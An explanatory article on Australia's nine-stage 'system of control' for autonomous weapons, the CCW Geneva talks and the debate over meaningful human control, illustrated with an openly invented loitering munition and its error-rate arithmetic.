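# Australia's "system of control" approach to military autonomy

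## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

The "system of control" is Australia's name for the legal, technical, training and command controls it applies at nine stages of a weapon's life, from law and policy through design and testing to the review after an operation. Australia described the system in a 2019 working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2, for states' talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Others in the talks had been asking for a single standard of human control over every attack, and Australia offered its nine stages instead.

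### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and navies have used them for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on the deck of a warship, can in its automatic mode detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire before a sailor could react. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British campaigning organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, gives the usual argument that such guns are lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where and for how long it runs.

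Loitering munitions are a newer and harder case. They are small aircraft with warheads that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. In many models, a person watching a video feed picks the target, but with the right software the munition can match the camera image to a stored target type and attack without an operator. The Strategist (2021), the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, noted that Israel and Turkey had already developed and deployed loitering weapons, and mentioned a report that a Turkish armed drone had "seemingly" chosen a human target by itself. This is a second-hand account of one incident, so it is weak evidence. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that forces in a few conflict zones had used drones able to strike independently, though not yet widely.

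Both the gun and the munition fit the definition, but in practice they differ in how much can change while they operate. Article 36 (2016) argued that, in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer period of operation make the outcome less predictable and so reduce the operator's control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's purpose may shift. Far more can change while a munition circles over a town for an hour than while a gun fires for a few seconds at objects closing on a ship.

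Other definitions use different criteria. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focused on autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The United States classifies weapons by the degree of human supervision, and Human Rights Watch by whether a person is in the loop, on the loop (watching, and able to step in) or out of it. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article on the Australian Army Research Centre's website, points out that all of these definitions exclude the ordinary armed drone, whose crew selects the target and fires from a distance.

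The position of weapons like the Phalanx is less settled. *Legal issues*, a chapter of a 2015 Australian Senate report, states that fully autonomous lethal platforms did not exist. The same paragraph describes the Aegis combat system, which the Royal Australian Navy's new destroyers were to carry, as an air defence system with autonomous modes under human supervision. A treaty's definition of autonomous weapons would therefore determine whether it covered weapons that navies already own.

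### The rules of attack, and who applies them

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons:

- Distinction: an attacker may direct attacks only against military personnel and military objects.
- Proportionality: an attacker may not strike even a legitimate target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
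- Precautions in attack: an attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing suitable means and methods, and calling the attack off if the facts change.

Distinction looks the most like an engineering problem, and its difficulty depends on the place. A weapon with a modest ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones might be adequate under the sea or in uninhabited open desert, but it would need a far greater ability in a city. Proportionality is a different kind of problem because no formula fixes how much civilian harm is too much, and lawyers and governments disagree about what counts as harm and what counts as military advantage. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* acknowledges that a machine would struggle with this test in a city, and adds that people are not obviously good at it either.

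The law places these duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains the rules on precautions, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On Article 36's reading, a weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying the rule of distinction. A commander has to foresee the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful. So the legal question about any autonomous weapon is whether the person who activates it knows enough, at that moment, to make the three judgments for everything the weapon then does.

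Lawyers disagree about how far ahead a person can make the legal judgments an attack requires. An "attack" in the legal sense may include several strikes on several objects, but it must have some boundary in space and time. The advocacy group Article 36 fears that autonomy will stretch this boundary until one approval at headquarters covers what used to be many separate decisions. It therefore argues that a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgment. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* presents a more permissive view, that commanders usually settle precautions when they plan an operation and that this is sufficient as long as the planning assumptions hold for the whole deployment. Both sides want a responsible commander. Their disagreement matters for Australia because its whole approach depends on the idea that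 judgments made early can count.

### How the Geneva talks work

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. Protocol IV of 1995, on blinding lasers, is the most cited precedent because it dealt with a weapon before armies depended on it. The CCW's 128 parties held a first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, with 87 countries present, and two more in 2015 and 2016. They then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill.

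Despite its name, the Group consists of government delegations, and it cannot make law. It discusses and drafts recommendations and sends them to the yearly meeting of the treaty's parties, which decides whether to renew its mandate. The 2026 mandate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether that instrument would be a binding protocol or something weaker.

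Both the Group and the parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A government that wants a new treaty therefore has to persuade all the others, including the states that are building the weapons. This favours governments that find existing law adequate, because that law stays in place if the talks produce nothing. The Review Conference of November 2026, a larger meeting of the parties, ended with two more years of talks planned and no commitment to binding rules.

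The Geneva talks have moved slowly, as the work on a definition shows. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's running draft, described a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target", and opened by stating that no part had consensus until the whole did. On 4 September 2026, nearly nine years after its first session, the Group adopted a report that included a characterization. The chair had already said, in a session the United Nations transcribed, that this was only a working characterization. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", a fair question because the text had to satisfy everyone.

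### Meaningful human control

The main rival to Australia's approach, "meaningful human control", began as a complaint about British policy. In 2013 the British government was promising that weapons would "always be under human control". Its 2011 military doctrine stated that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* compared the two statements. If both could be true, "human control" excluded very little, because somebody always sets some of the parameters of a mission. Article 36 therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also credits to the organisation.

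The 2013 version had three requirements. The operator and planners needed adequate information about the target area, why each object was selected, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person had to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack had to be accountable for the outcome.

By 2016 Article 36 had reworked the idea of meaningful human control around two premises. The first was that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. The second was that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding why, is not really in control. From these it drew four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. It did not say how much of each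 would be enough. The word "meaningful" marked a threshold that states would have to negotiate, and Article 36 thought that critics who called the word vague had missed this. The critics still had a point, because weapons designers can't yet work to a standard whose threshold has not been set.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. A version of the concept that circulated among defence analysts also had three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that they act lawfully; and the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. The United States avoided the phrase, and its 2012 directive, apparently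 the first national policy on autonomous weapons, instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons.

Lawyers also disagreed about the legal status of meaningful human control. Some treated it as a new principle alongside distinction and proportionality. Others held that it adds nothing, because a commander who obeys the existing rules will exercise control anyway. At the 2014 meeting, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks.

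Several of these versions already include design, testing or training. The organisation Article 36 itself describes human control as part of a wider system, so the idea that control begins long before an attack did not originate with Australia. Article 36 adds that a person must at some point bring together the information from all those earlier steps in one informed judgment about a particular attack. The main disagreement is over whether the earlier steps can ever replace that judgment.

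### Australia's position before 2019

Several Australian bodies share the work on military autonomy. "Defence" means the Department of Defence together with the Australian Defence Force (ADF). The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the department's research arm. Devitt and Copeland (2021) explain in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that Defence Legal is responsible for reviewing new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Devitt worked at Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), a research centre launched in 2018 as Australia's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre.

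Australia had no firm view on autonomous weapons at first. Its ambassador, Peter Woolcott, told the 2014 meeting that the topic had raised "many more questions than answers", that any such weapon must comply with existing international law, and that Australia would eventually like a definition. Australia made no statement at the 2015 meeting.

The first substantial Australian document came from parliament. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* (2015) records that on 28 October 2014 the Senate asked its Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade References Committee to look into the ADF's possible use of unmanned platforms. The inquiry was mostly about drones, with autonomous weapons a side issue, and much of the legal evidence was reassuring. Tim McCormack of Melbourne Law School said existing law was adequate for unmanned systems, including armed, remotely piloted ones. Defence promised that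 "a trained operator will remain responsible" wherever lethal force was involved, and Rear Admiral Peter Quinn said that Australian unmanned systems keep a human in the loop who retains ultimate control. These promises differ because an operator can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own target, but it is much less clear that such an operator is in the loop.

In the final chapter of its June 2015 report, Parliament of Australia's *Conclusion*, the committee wrote that it was "not convinced" that the law of armed conflict and existing arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons. It accepted that a sufficiently advanced weapon might one day follow the law more closely than a stressed pilot, but it wanted regulation until there was evidence of that. It thought an additional CCW protocol was the most likely route. It recommended that the government support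 international efforts to establish a regulatory regime for autonomous weapons, and that the ADF review whether its own policies were adequate, with the American directive as a possible model.

In Geneva, however, Australia (2017) called a "sweeping prohibition" premature at the Group's first session and emphasised Article 36 reviews, though it also warned that cheap autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups. A week later, in its *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017), it said it was a "logical impossibility" for an uncontrolled or unpredictable system to have military utility or pass a weapons review. On 21 November 2018 Australia (2018) repeated that a ban was premature because states had no agreed definition, did not broadly understand the technology or how forces might use it, and disagreed about whether such weapons existed. It also asked for more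 attention to the benefits, such as fewer civilian casualties.

The word "premature" does not rule out later regulation, and the Senate committee had also expected regulation to wait for definitions. But the committee wanted Australia to work towards new rules in the meantime, whereas the delegation asked for more discussion and better use of existing rules.

The claim about military utility is the weaker part of the government's case. No commander would want a robot that nobody controls, but a hard-pressed commander might well accept some unpredictability in exchange for reach. The claim is therefore much less convincing for a loitering munition that performs exactly as designed, but over too wide an area and too long a period for anyone to foresee what it will meet. It is also unclear whether a weapons review would catch the problem. The advocacy group Article 36 objected in 2016 that if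 autonomy loosens the legal concept of an attack, it also loosens the test that reviewers apply.

In both years Australia also asked for the talks to pay more attention to how modern militaries exercise human control in practice, which its 2019 paper tried to show.

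## The nine stages of control

Australia brought its paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, to the Group of Governmental Experts' session of 25 to 29 March 2019. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it with five other government working papers. With its nine stages, Australia answered one of the session's guiding questions in nearly the same words. The question asked how people were involved in the use of force with existing weapons "over different stages of their life cycle", and the examples given to delegates included air defence systems, naval mines and loitering weapons.

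According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), Australia described in a 2019 paper a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every point from design to use. It submitted the paper alongside its 2018 paper on Article 36 reviews. The Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the two papers as an attempt to show that existing international humanitarian law is enough to regulate current and foreseeable weapons. Devitt and Copeland quote the 2019 paper's conclusion that if states uphold their existing obligations, "there is no need to implement a specific ban on AWS, at this time". The phrase "at this time" leaves room for later rules, as the word "premature" had in 2017 and 2018.

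This section relies on later descriptions of the paper. Devitt and Copeland list the nine titles in order. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes the contents of the stages in five groups, so matching them to the nine titles takes some interpretation. In *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, Sanders, a University of Queensland researcher and former Australian Army legal officer, explains how the stages connect. These descriptions agree on the sequence but give little detail about who signs what, and some of that detail comes from Defence's other policies and doctrine.

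### From policy to a weapon in service

Stage one, the legal and policy framework, is the government's responsibility. Ministers decide what they want the armed forces to be able to do, and publish their decisions in White Papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies. Sanders treats these documents as guidance on what the military should acquire and the broad settings in which it should consider using it. The law also applies from this stage. Devitt lists human rights, constitutional obligations and the values of society among the constraints on a technology from its inception. The limits set at this stage on what designers may build are general, for instance that Australia wants a weapon for use against ships and not one that targets people.

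In stage two, design and development, engineers and capability staff turn that direction into a weapon. They decide what it can do, where they expect forces to use it, how to secure its code, which safeguards it carries and how a person will interact with it. They record these decisions in a specification, which testers later check the weapon against. Some of the decisions are very hard to reverse. For example, if the designers leave out any means of calling off an attack, commanders using the weapon ten years later will not be able to call one off. Devitt wants commanders involved this early because the interface determines how much of the situation they will be able to understand during an operation.

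The third stage is testing, evaluation and review. Testers check the whole system and its parts, verify the software, measure reliability and identify limitations. This stage also includes the Article 36 review, which determines whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so lawyers can approve a weapon for some uses and refuse it for others. Sanders writes that reviewers of an autonomous weapon must make several separate decisions about its performance, including whether the software identifies the programmed target well enough from sensor data and whether the weapon can break off an attack when something else appears inside the area that its warhead would damage. The stage produces test reports and a legal finding, and any conditions in them should bind everyone who handles the weapon afterwards.

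In its verification programs, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) has treated trust as a yes-or-no matter, where a system passes only if it demonstrates the behaviour that engineers deduced it should have. The ADF acknowledges in its concept that this method is hard to apply to systems whose performance changes with the data they receive. It therefore calls for checks on data and algorithms before, during and after an operation, which a single test campaign at stage three can't provide for a weapon that keeps learning.

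Stage four covers acceptance, training and certification. The military takes the weapon into service with its known faults, and the first operators train in handling it and in the law that governs its use. For systems with AI, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) makes an "Accountable Officer" responsible for those faults. This is the official answerable for a capability at its current point in the life cycle. The officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and must communicate them before handing responsibility to the next officer. The policy gives the move from acquisition into service as an example of a handover that needs a record. This rule came six years after the 2019 paper.

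### From the store to the attack

Stage five, pre-deployment selection, begins when the government and senior commanders give guidance for a particular operation and planners choose the weapons to take. Sanders notes that the whole sequence, from first conception to deployment, may take decades, so the people who wrote the first limits may have retired by the time a force goes to war. Planners need the certified limits in front of them when they choose. If they are preparing to fight in a city, for example, they should leave behind a weapon that testers approved only for the desert.

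In stage six, planners set the weapon use parameters. For each selected weapon, they decide where forces may use it in this operation, for how long and against what. Sanders calls the controls "structured and nested", meaning that each one fits inside those before it. Planners may therefore set a smaller area than the legal reviewers approved, but they must go back to the reviewers if they want a larger one.

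In stage seven, pre-deployment certification and training, operators who already know the weapon prepare to use it in particular terrain under the rules of a particular operation. This stage differs from stage four in its focus on a specific unit and place. Devitt groups the training with the government's approval to deploy and the planning of the force's composition. The stage produces a certificate that the unit is ready. Without it, a commander at the next stage has no crew qualified to use the weapon.

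Stage eight, strategic and military controls for the use of force, involves the most people. Its documents include rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how a force may use weapons, and targeting directives, which govern the choice of targets. The Australian Defence Force's doctrine publication *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) states that the Chief of the Defence Force requires "visibility and control" of the targeting process, because one tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect. Below the Chief, commanders at several levels have authority to approve attacks, down to the person who launches the weapon.

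For robotic systems, the ADF concept adds that commanders need enough information to choose a level of human control for each system and setting. Technical advisers should explain how the system carries out its mission and the risks of that method. Sanders also expects written orders to become more detailed. Unlike rules of engagement for a rifle, those for an autonomous weapon will have to specify which steps of the targeting process a soldier may leave to the weapon.

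Stage nine is after-action evaluation. Evaluators compare what the weapon and its users did with what the earlier stages permitted. According to Devitt, this evaluation can cover any of the stages, and the military must keep an auditable record of its decisions throughout.

### The soldier's rifle

Almost all of this would apply to a weapon with no software. Sanders gives the example of a soldier firing a rifle. The government directs the army to acquire the rifle. Testers assess whether it performs as expected, and lawyers confirm that it meets legal standards in its expected use. The soldier learns how to operate it and what its limits are. Commanders authorise its use and control when and how the soldier may fire.

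The Canberra Working Group, a group of scholars and practitioners who met in the Australian capital in April 2019, saw the same continuity in aviation. Its *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, published by E-International Relations, reports that several states use the same control procedures for conventional and remotely piloted aircraft. The group thought autonomous aircraft would probably need only incremental changes to these procedures, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the specific requirements. A remotely piloted aircraft still has a crew who choose the target, which weakens the precedent.

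A soldier with a rifle looks at the target and can decline to fire, so the government, the testers and the trainers never have to make up for a missing judgment at the end. When a weapon chooses its own target, they have to make some of the soldier's judgments in advance, and their own decisions become harder. Sanders observes that testers can fairly easily assess how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance, but have much more difficulty assessing whether software will recognise a lawful target in a place they never visited. The stages can stay the same, but each must meet a considerably higher standard. Sanders finds that Australia has yet to set those standards.

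### An invented loitering munition

The munition in this example and all its numbers are invented. It is a small electric aircraft that carries a camera and a warhead and flies at 100 kilometres an hour. The ADF wants it for finding mobile air-defence launchers. After launch, it searches an area, compares the camera image with a stored target type and dives on a match without waiting for approval. An operator watching its video feed can cancel the dive. It is therefore an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop.

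Five of the nine stages set or tighten its main limits.

| Stage | Who sets the limit | Permitted target | Search area | Flight time | The munition must abort if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government | Military vehicles, never people | None set | None set | A person cancels |
| 2 | Designers | Tracked air-defence launchers only | Up to 100 km² | Up to 60 minutes | It detects a person within 50 m, the match score falls below 95%, or the video link drops for 10 seconds |
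| 3 | Testers and legal reviewers | Unchanged | Up to 50 km², open country only | Up to 40 minutes | It detects a person within 80 m |
| 6 | Operational planners | Unchanged | Up to 25 km² | Up to 30 minutes | It also detects a civilian vehicle within 80 m |
| 8 | Commander | Unchanged | 12 km² in one valley | Up to 20 minutes | The commander withdraws the order |

The government first rules out human targets and requires that a person be able to cancel any attack. The designers store only one target type in the software, so even a commander who wants to attack other vehicles cannot select them as targets. The 60-minute limit is the battery life. When the munition aborts, it flies to an empty spot the crew chose before launch and comes down there.

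At stage three, the testers fly the munition past bulldozers, excavators and other tracked civilian machines. In open country, the software mistakes 1 machine in 500 for a launcher. At the edge of a town, where walls and parked vehicles hide part of the outline, it mistakes 1 in 20. The testers also find that fragments from the warhead travel further than the designers calculated, so they raise the safety distance from 50 to 80 metres. The legal reviewers approve the munition for open country only.

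The army accepts the munition at stage four and certifies its first operators, none of whom may watch more than two munitions at once. Some years later, at stage five, the government prepares an operation in farmland. Planners select the munition for the force going there but not for a second force bound for a port city. At stage six they write the limits for the operation, and at stage seven the crews rehearse against the kinds of farm machinery they will see. One crew cancels too slowly in rehearsal and does not deploy with the weapon.

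The area limit shows how one stage depends on figures from others. If the software has a probability *e* of error for each civilian machine it examines, and it examines *n* machines once each with independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. The testers supply *e*, which is 1 in 500 in open country. The planners supply *n*, which they estimate at one tracked civilian machine for every 5 square kilometres of farmland. A search of 50 square kilometres would therefore cover about 10 machines, with a 2 per cent chance of a false match. The chance falls to 1 per cent for 25 square kilometres and just under 0.5 per cent for the commander's 12. Flight time needs a limit too, because on a long flight the camera can examine the same machines again, and each examination is another chance of error.

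A commander needs both numbers to estimate the risk of the attack. Knowing that the software is right 499 times in 500 is not enough, because the risk also depends on how many bulldozers are in the valley. The combined figure estimates how often the software will pick the wrong object. As part of the legal judgment, the commander must still decide whether the expected harm to civilians around the correct target would be excessive.

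On the morning of the attack, the commander learns that a launcher is hidden in the valley. After checking the rules of engagement and taking legal and technical advice, the commander orders a search to start at 6:00, when the fields are usually empty.

### Who can still stop the attack

Many people could have prevented this attack before 6:00, but most of them only by preventing a whole class of attacks. A minister can forbid human targets and a legal reviewer can keep the munition out of towns, but neither will ever hear about this valley. People at stages one to seven decide which attacks are possible, and no one decides about this particular attack until stage eight.

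In stage eight, the opportunities to intervene run out quickly. The commander can withhold the order, and the crew can hold the launch if they see a tractor on the road. After launch, only the operator can intervene directly, though others can contact the operator. At 6:11 the software finds a match, and the operator's screen shows it for 10 seconds. The munition then dives from 400 metres away at 50 metres a second, which takes 8 seconds. The cancel command works until 3 seconds before impact, so the operator has 15 seconds to use it, and may have to divide their attention if the second munition finds something at the same moment.

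If the launcher's crew surrendered at 6:05, the vehicle would still match the stored target type because it would look the same. To meet the duty to call off an attack when the facts change, someone would have to radio the operator, and the operator would have to cancel within the 15-second window.

The ADF concept instead has four levels of human control, which are full control, in the loop, on the loop, and "human starts the loop", in which a person sets the parameters, starts the system and has no further part in the task. The concept's example is a notional aircraft that finds targets and prepares its weapons, then waits for a person to confirm the attack. Unlike the invented munition, it doesn't attack if its operator does nothing. It also doesn't attack if it loses communications.

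As Sanders reads the system of control, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, given the right design choices and deployment controls. If that is correct, the nine stages do not require the operator's 15 seconds. The munition has a cancel command because the invented government asked for one at stage one, and another government could complete all nine stages without asking for one.

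### When an early limit goes missing

The limits in the example would last for different reasons. The battery runs out after 60 minutes whatever the orders are. The ban on search areas above 100 square kilometres is in the software, so it lasts until someone changes it. But the "open country only" limit is written in a legal finding, and it lasts only as long as each official passes it to the next.

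Suppose the officer who accepts the munition at stage four writes a summary that gives the false-match rate as 1 in 500 but omits that this figure holds only in open country. The planners at stage six see no restriction on terrain, so they limit only the area and the time. At stage eight the commander draws a 12-square-kilometre box that includes the edge of a town, where there are 10 excavators and bulldozers on building sites. The false-match rate there is actually 1 in 20, so the chance of at least one false match is about 40 per cent, while the commander believes it is about half of 1 per cent.

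After stage four, everyone in this scenario follows the rules they have. The area and flight time are within bounds, and the crew is certified. Adding more people to the later stages would not necessarily help if they all worked from the same summary. The abort conditions offer some protection, though less than the commander might expect. The camera may well detect a person walking beside an excavator, but it is unlikely to see the driver in the cab. The remaining safeguard is the operator, who has 15 seconds to question a match that the software rates above 95 per cent.

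Sanders writes that Australia still needs to specify how limits from one stage will be enforced at the others, and how each contributes to the lawfulness of the whole. One method is to build a written limit into the machine. Sanders gives the example of a control, set during programming or deployment, that prevents a weapon from being used for strikes in which it cannot adequately assess proportionality. In the invented case, mission software with a map of built-up areas could reject the commander's box.

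The Australian Department of Defence's 2025 policy uses an administrative safeguard, documented handovers between Accountable Officers. It would have required the officer at stage four to pass on the munition's limitations as well as its error rate. Omitting the limitations would therefore have breached the policy and been easier to trace afterwards, but the requirement does not prevent a bad summary.

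Devitt proposes a single document, the "advance control directive", which a commander would sign before an operation. It is modelled on the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. It would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather for which the weapon has assurance, the missions and parameters the commander authorises, the legal obligations, the lines of responsibility and the records the system must keep. The directive for the invented munition would include both "open country only" and the search area. Devitt says Australia has not committed to the idea.

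A limit can also disappear because someone has a good reason to remove it. Air-defence units often have jammers, and the munition aborts when it loses its video link for 10 seconds. If half of the munitions turn away before reaching their targets, a commander will want to switch that rule off. The change might take one line in a settings file, and it would move the weapon from "human on the loop" to "human starts the loop". Nobody could then reliably stop it for up to 20 minutes after launch. The ADF concept requires robotic systems to be able to operate at several levels of human control, so Defence wants this kind of switch. The testers and lawyers at stage three therefore have to examine the weapon at every level the switch allows. If they examined it only with a working link, their finding does not cover the attack the commander now wants to make.

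Software that learns in service poses the same problem, even if nobody changes a setting. The ADF's notional aircraft improves its target recognition as it collects data, and an operator corrects its mistakes. When communications fail and the operator can no longer correct it, the aircraft restricts its own learning so that wrong data does not bias it. This safeguard is sensible, but even correct learning produces a recogniser that differs from the one that was tested.

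### How stage nine feeds back

Sanders describes after-action evaluation as a feedback loop that connects all the stages, so evaluators should be able to send a finding back to whichever stage produced the fault. They need records to do this. Under the ADF concept, Defence should be able to trace the decisions of both people and machines, and the reasons for them, so that it can evaluate performance and take remedial action. A loitering munition has to be designed with this in mind, because it destroys itself when it attacks and its records survive only if it transmits them in flight. An enemy who jams the link also prevents evaluators from getting those records.

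Suppose the munition in the valley hit an excavator. The evaluators have the video, a match score of 97 per cent, a log of the operator's screen, the commander's order and the legal finding. If they discover that the tests did not include that model of excavator, they refer the problem to stage three. If the harvest had begun and the valley held far more machines than the planners assumed, stage six needs a smaller area or a better estimate. If the operator had a clear picture and did not cancel, the cause might be poor training at stage seven. It might equally lie in stage two, because 15 seconds may be too short for anyone to cancel.

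Corrections take effect at very different speeds. A commander at stage eight can suspend the munition the same afternoon. Retraining the recogniser takes much longer, and the testers must then repeat their work, because a change that makes the software better with excavators may make it worse with bulldozers. The weapon may also need another legal review. In a policy of July that year, the Australian Department of Defence (2020) required legal review of any "new or materially modified" weapon and told staff to involve its lawyers at all formal decision gates. Retraining the recogniser looks like a material modification, since it changes what the weapon will attack. It is harder to judge whether a small software patch counts, and in wartime there will be strong pressure to classify every patch as small.

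The loop is also slow to reveal rare faults. At the error rate in the example, 100 flights over similar valleys would pass about 240 civilian machines, with about a 38 per cent chance of at least one false match. The evaluators would therefore probably see no false matches and learn little about whether the testers' figure was right. Even an error rate several times higher could produce only one or two wrong attacks over those flights.

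Cancelled dives and aborted flights could provide much more information, because an operator who catches a false match reveals the same fault before anyone is hurt. Devitt describes stage nine as an evaluation of the use of force, which on a narrow reading would exclude a dive that the operator cancelled. The 2025 policy is broader for AI systems. It requires ongoing assurance and after-action evaluation at every stage of the life cycle, and its controls include reviews after incidents. Under such a rule, the designers would already have had a reason to reconsider the 15 seconds when the crew cancelled too slowly in the stage seven rehearsal, before the munition had flown in the valley.

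## The case for and against control spread over many stages

Australia used the nine stages as an argument against a single standard of human control, as well as a description of its own practice.

### Australia's argument

Australia did not set its reasoning out in steps, but its paper and its officials' statements amount to this:

1. Armed forces already control force through many decisions, which different people make over the whole life of a weapon.
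2. The best point for human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.
3. A standard fixed at the moment of attack would therefore be too strict for some weapons, and for all of them it would overlook most of the control that people have.
4. So states should judge the whole chain of decisions, and existing law is enough for that.

The first premise is true even of a soldier's rifle, and Devitt notes that militaries have controlled weapons containing software for more than 40 years. The best-known statement of the second premise came from General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, at a Senate hearing in October 2019. Asked where the human is in the system, he said "there is no one answer now" and there would not be one in the future. Caldwell (2020) quotes him in *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for the Australian campaign group SafeGround.

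The examples of a rifle and a ship's gun that shoots down missiles support Campbell. With the rifle, the soldier's judgment at the trigger matters most. With the ship's gun, nobody has time to judge each missile, so the useful judgment comes when the captain switches on the automatic mode. Devitt adds the opposite case of an underwater vehicle that travels for days while almost nothing happens. A person watching it in real time would soon stop paying attention.

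Devitt also gives a reason why early judgments can be better. Training can speed up practised reactions but not deliberate reasoning. A commander who plans an attack a week ahead, with lawyers, engineers and a simulation to replay, can reason in a way that an operator with 15 seconds cannot. A rule that counted only the operator's judgment would put the legal weight on the person in the worst position to reason carefully.

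*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that does not represent its official position, argues that a human still decides to launch an attack when the weapon is autonomous, though the nature of that decision may change. The operator may still choose individual targets, or may make only a broad, "policy-like" decision and leave individual cases to software. The same law applies to both kinds of decision.

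The argument is weakest at the third step. It works against a rule that a person must approve every shot, but the main rival proposal is more flexible. A rule can require someone to make an informed judgment about each attack without specifying exactly when. The captain who switches on the gun for the next few minutes could satisfy such a rule, and perhaps a commander who sends a munition to search one valley for 20 minutes could too. The timing of their judgments would differ, as Campbell said it would, but the same rule would cover both.

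Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, doubted that one control protocol could suit everything from a weapon hunting targets among civilians to a defence against incoming rockets. They also rejected a Dutch proposal that placed human control at the planning stage. They thought it unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which planners do not know about in advance, and deeply problematic where civilians are present. Their doubts about a single protocol support Australia's second premise, but their objections to the Dutch proposal also apply to the nine stages if a government treats control at the planning stage as sufficient.

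### What the rivals propose

Those who want human judgment over each attack start from the people whom the law addresses. SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm peace research institute working with the ICRC, said the central question was how humans can keep their necessary role in decisions to use force "in specific attacks", however sophisticated the technology. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, set a demanding standard in 2012. The person who verifies the target and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, be trained and well informed, and be accountable. The operator of the hypothetical loitering munition would fail Asaro's test simply for lack of time. The commander who ordered the search might pass it, if knowing the valley and the target type counts as verifying the target.

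The ICRC proposes a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest. It would prohibit unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). For the rest, ICRC (2021) listed four kinds of limit. The invented munition, searching for an air-defence launcher in farmland, shows how these limits would work.

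| Limit on | The ICRC's example or aim | The invented munition |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature | Passes: it attacks only air-defence launchers |
| Duration, area and scale | Small enough for human judgment and control over a specific attack | Arguable: 20 minutes over 12 km² |
| Situation of use | No civilians or civilian objects present | Fails: the valley contains farm machinery |
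| Human-machine interaction | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Arguable: the operator has 15 seconds |

An operation could pass through all nine Australian stages and still fail the requirement in the third row. Planners set each of these limits during the stages, but each government decides what the limits are. The example's ban on human targets matches the ICRC's second prohibition, but the invented government could lift it whenever it chose.

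*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), an ICRC paper for that year's Geneva talks, explains the reasoning behind the ICRC's limits. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when or where, and limits on task, area and time reduce that uncertainty. The ICRC called supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements", and doubted that such weapons could be lawful outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

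Campaigners go further, and accuracy is only part of their concern. Caldwell argued that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity even if the machine judges well, and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone fields them. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) later made a more detailed demand for a treaty that would impose a general duty to maintain meaningful human control, ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and set positive obligations for all other autonomous weapons.

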